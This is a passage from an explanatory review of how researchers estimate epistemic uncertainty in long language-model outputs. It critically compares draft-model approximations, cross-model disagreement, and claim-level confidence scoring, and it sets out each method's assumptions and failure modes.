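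In news summarisation, 48% of Qwen's summaries were acceptable, against 12% to 20% for the other models. But for Qwen, the epistemic term, which scores disagreement, had an AUROC of 0.31, so it tended to be higher for good summaries than for bad ones. The paper calls all ten tasks long-form generation, but most of them have a short correct answer. Summarisation leaves the most room for different valid texts, and it is also the task where the score was most clearly misleading for Qwen.

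### Small models as stand-ins for a large one

Comparing a large model with several others of similar size takes a lot of compute, so Park and colleagues estimate its epistemic uncertainty with much smaller draft models. Developers already use draft models to speed up text generation. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run.

The method starts from an exact identity for the average divergence of the drafts from the large model:

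average KL(draft ‖ target) = disagreement among drafts + KL(average draft ‖ target)

Here "target" is the average prediction of several plausible versions of the large model. If the drafts resembled those versions, the left side would be the usual mutual information. Park and colleagues assume that they do, and estimate it in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to create three altered copies.
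2. Train one model to imitate the average prediction of such copies, so that a single run can replace running them all.
3. Let the 8-billion-parameter model write four solutions to each problem in a training set, and train six draft models with 3 billion parameters on separate parts of this material.
4. For each token, add the disagreement among the drafts to the distance between their average and the model from step 2.

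The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 50% on a yes/no question. If one draft model gives it 90% and another gives it 10%, the drafts disagree by 0.53 bits and their average matches the large model, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. If both drafts give 90%, they don't disagree, but their average differs from the large model by 0.53 bits, so the estimate is the same. In the second case the drafts may just be worse than the large model, in which case the method counts their error as the large model's ignorance.

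The tests compared the estimate with the disagreement among the three noisy copies, which is itself a doubtful measure of ignorance. The estimate's typical error was 0.327 with untrained drafts and 0.204 with trained ones, a reduction of about 38%. The reduction was about 33% compared with MiniLLM, an existing way of training small models to imitate large ones. With drafts of 1 billion parameters, training reduced the error by 22%.

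Park and colleagues credit the improvement to training the drafts on different data. But another version divided the data too, and also gave each draft a different noisy starting point. Its error was 0.314, hardly better than with no training, so different data can't be the whole explanation.

Training also improved the ranking of tokens only slightly, raising the rank correlation with the reference from 0.88 to 0.92. Untrained drafts detected wrong solutions about as well as trained ones (AUROC 0.785 and 0.784) and as TokUR, a method that perturbs the large model itself (0.782). The trained drafts did give better calibrated error probabilities, but a developer who only wants to find likely mistakes could apparently use small models without the special training.

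The savings depend on the size of the draft models. Running six 1-billion-parameter drafts and the 8-billion-parameter model once takes 42% less computation than running the large model three times. With 3-billion-parameter drafts, the same setup takes slightly more computation than those three runs.

All the tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that each have one numerical answer, rather than open-ended text. The models wrote out their reasoning, so the method scored tokens in longer passages, but the tests did not check whether it could distinguish a free choice of words from a gap in knowledge.

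### Splitting long answers into claims

Another approach breaks a long text into pieces that are either true or false. Farquhar and colleagues did this for 21 biographies, and Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compare many versions of the idea. The general procedure has three stages:

1. Split the answer into sentences or single claims. A language model extracts the claims.
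2. Give each piece a confidence score, based on other answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt.
3. Combine the scores into one score for the whole answer, or remove the doubtful claims from it.

The second stage can work in four ways. The simplest is to check whether each of the other answers entails the claim. Another is to split those answers into claims too, and compare the original claim with the most similar one in each answer. A third is to build a network that links every claim to the answers that support it, and score central claims higher. The last is to ask the model questions about the claim, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

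Splitting removes most of the harmless variety in wording and order, but not the variety in what an answer includes. Suppose one description of Vänern mentions a nearby castle and another doesn't. A program that compares texts might put the probability that the second description supports the claim at 5%, that it contradicts the claim at 1%, and that it does neither at 94%. There are three common ways to turn this into a score:

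| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of no contradiction | 1 − 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Support as a share of support and contradiction | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) | 0.83 |

The first score counts an omission as a sign of doubt, while the second counts it as almost no evidence against the claim, so choosing between them means deciding how to treat legitimate variety. Asking a question about the castle avoids this problem because every reply then has to address the castle, but it requires more runs of the model.

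Bouchard and colleagues tested several language models on questions requiring long factual answers, including a new set of 400 questions on chemistry, physics, biology and geography. Checking each claim directly against other answers to the same question worked as well as or better than more complicated claim-level methods. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, which can mix true and false claims. Removing low-confidence claims was highly effective at making answers more accurate, though it can also remove true ones and leave answers less complete.

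These scores predict factual error but don't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Bouchard and colleagues define a higher score as meaning that a claim is more likely to be correct. Doubt about a single factual claim usually comes from missing knowledge, so predicting error and isolating epistemic uncertainty are largely the same task, as they are for trivia questions. But the scores are based only on one model's own answers, so a mistake that the model always repeats gets a high score. The method also can't assess text that makes no factual claims, such as a poem or a piece of advice.

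### What each method treats as the truth

The methods differ most in what they use in place of a perfect model, and each substitute leads to errors of its own:

| Method | Substitute for the truth | Ignorance it can miss | Variety it can mistake for ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | A larger model's confidence | Facts that neither model has learned, and confident mistakes | Wording that the larger model has memorised |
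| Disagreement in meaning | Answers from models of similar size | Mistakes that all the models share | Valid answers that the other models don't give |
| Draft models | Noisy copies of the large model | Mistakes that the copies repeat | Acceptable wording on which the drafts differ from the large model |
| Claim-level scoring | The model's own other answers | Mistakes that the model repeats | True details that the other answers leave out |

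The substitutes also differ in how independent they are of the model under test. Models from other developers are the most independent, though Hamidieh and colleagues caution that similar training data can cause all of them to make the same mistake. Noisy copies and repeated answers are the least independent, because they come from the tested model's own weights. The larger model used for the probe lies in between. In the LLaMA and Pythia experiments, it belonged to the same family as the small model and was trained on the same data.

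Ahdritz and colleagues tried to do without a substitute by writing prompts for which the kind of uncertainty was known in advance. They took pairs of related items from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and wrote prompts in both directions. "Stockholm is located in" has one right continuation, so uncertainty about what comes next should be epistemic. "Sweden is home to" has many, so the uncertainty should be mostly aleatoric. But they could not produce a varied enough set of prompts, and the models often did not respond as intended to the ones they had. Tomov and colleagues later estimated the legitimate variety for short questions by counting Wikipedia passages. Neither approach extends easily to whole essays, because no database lists the acceptable ones or how often each should occur.
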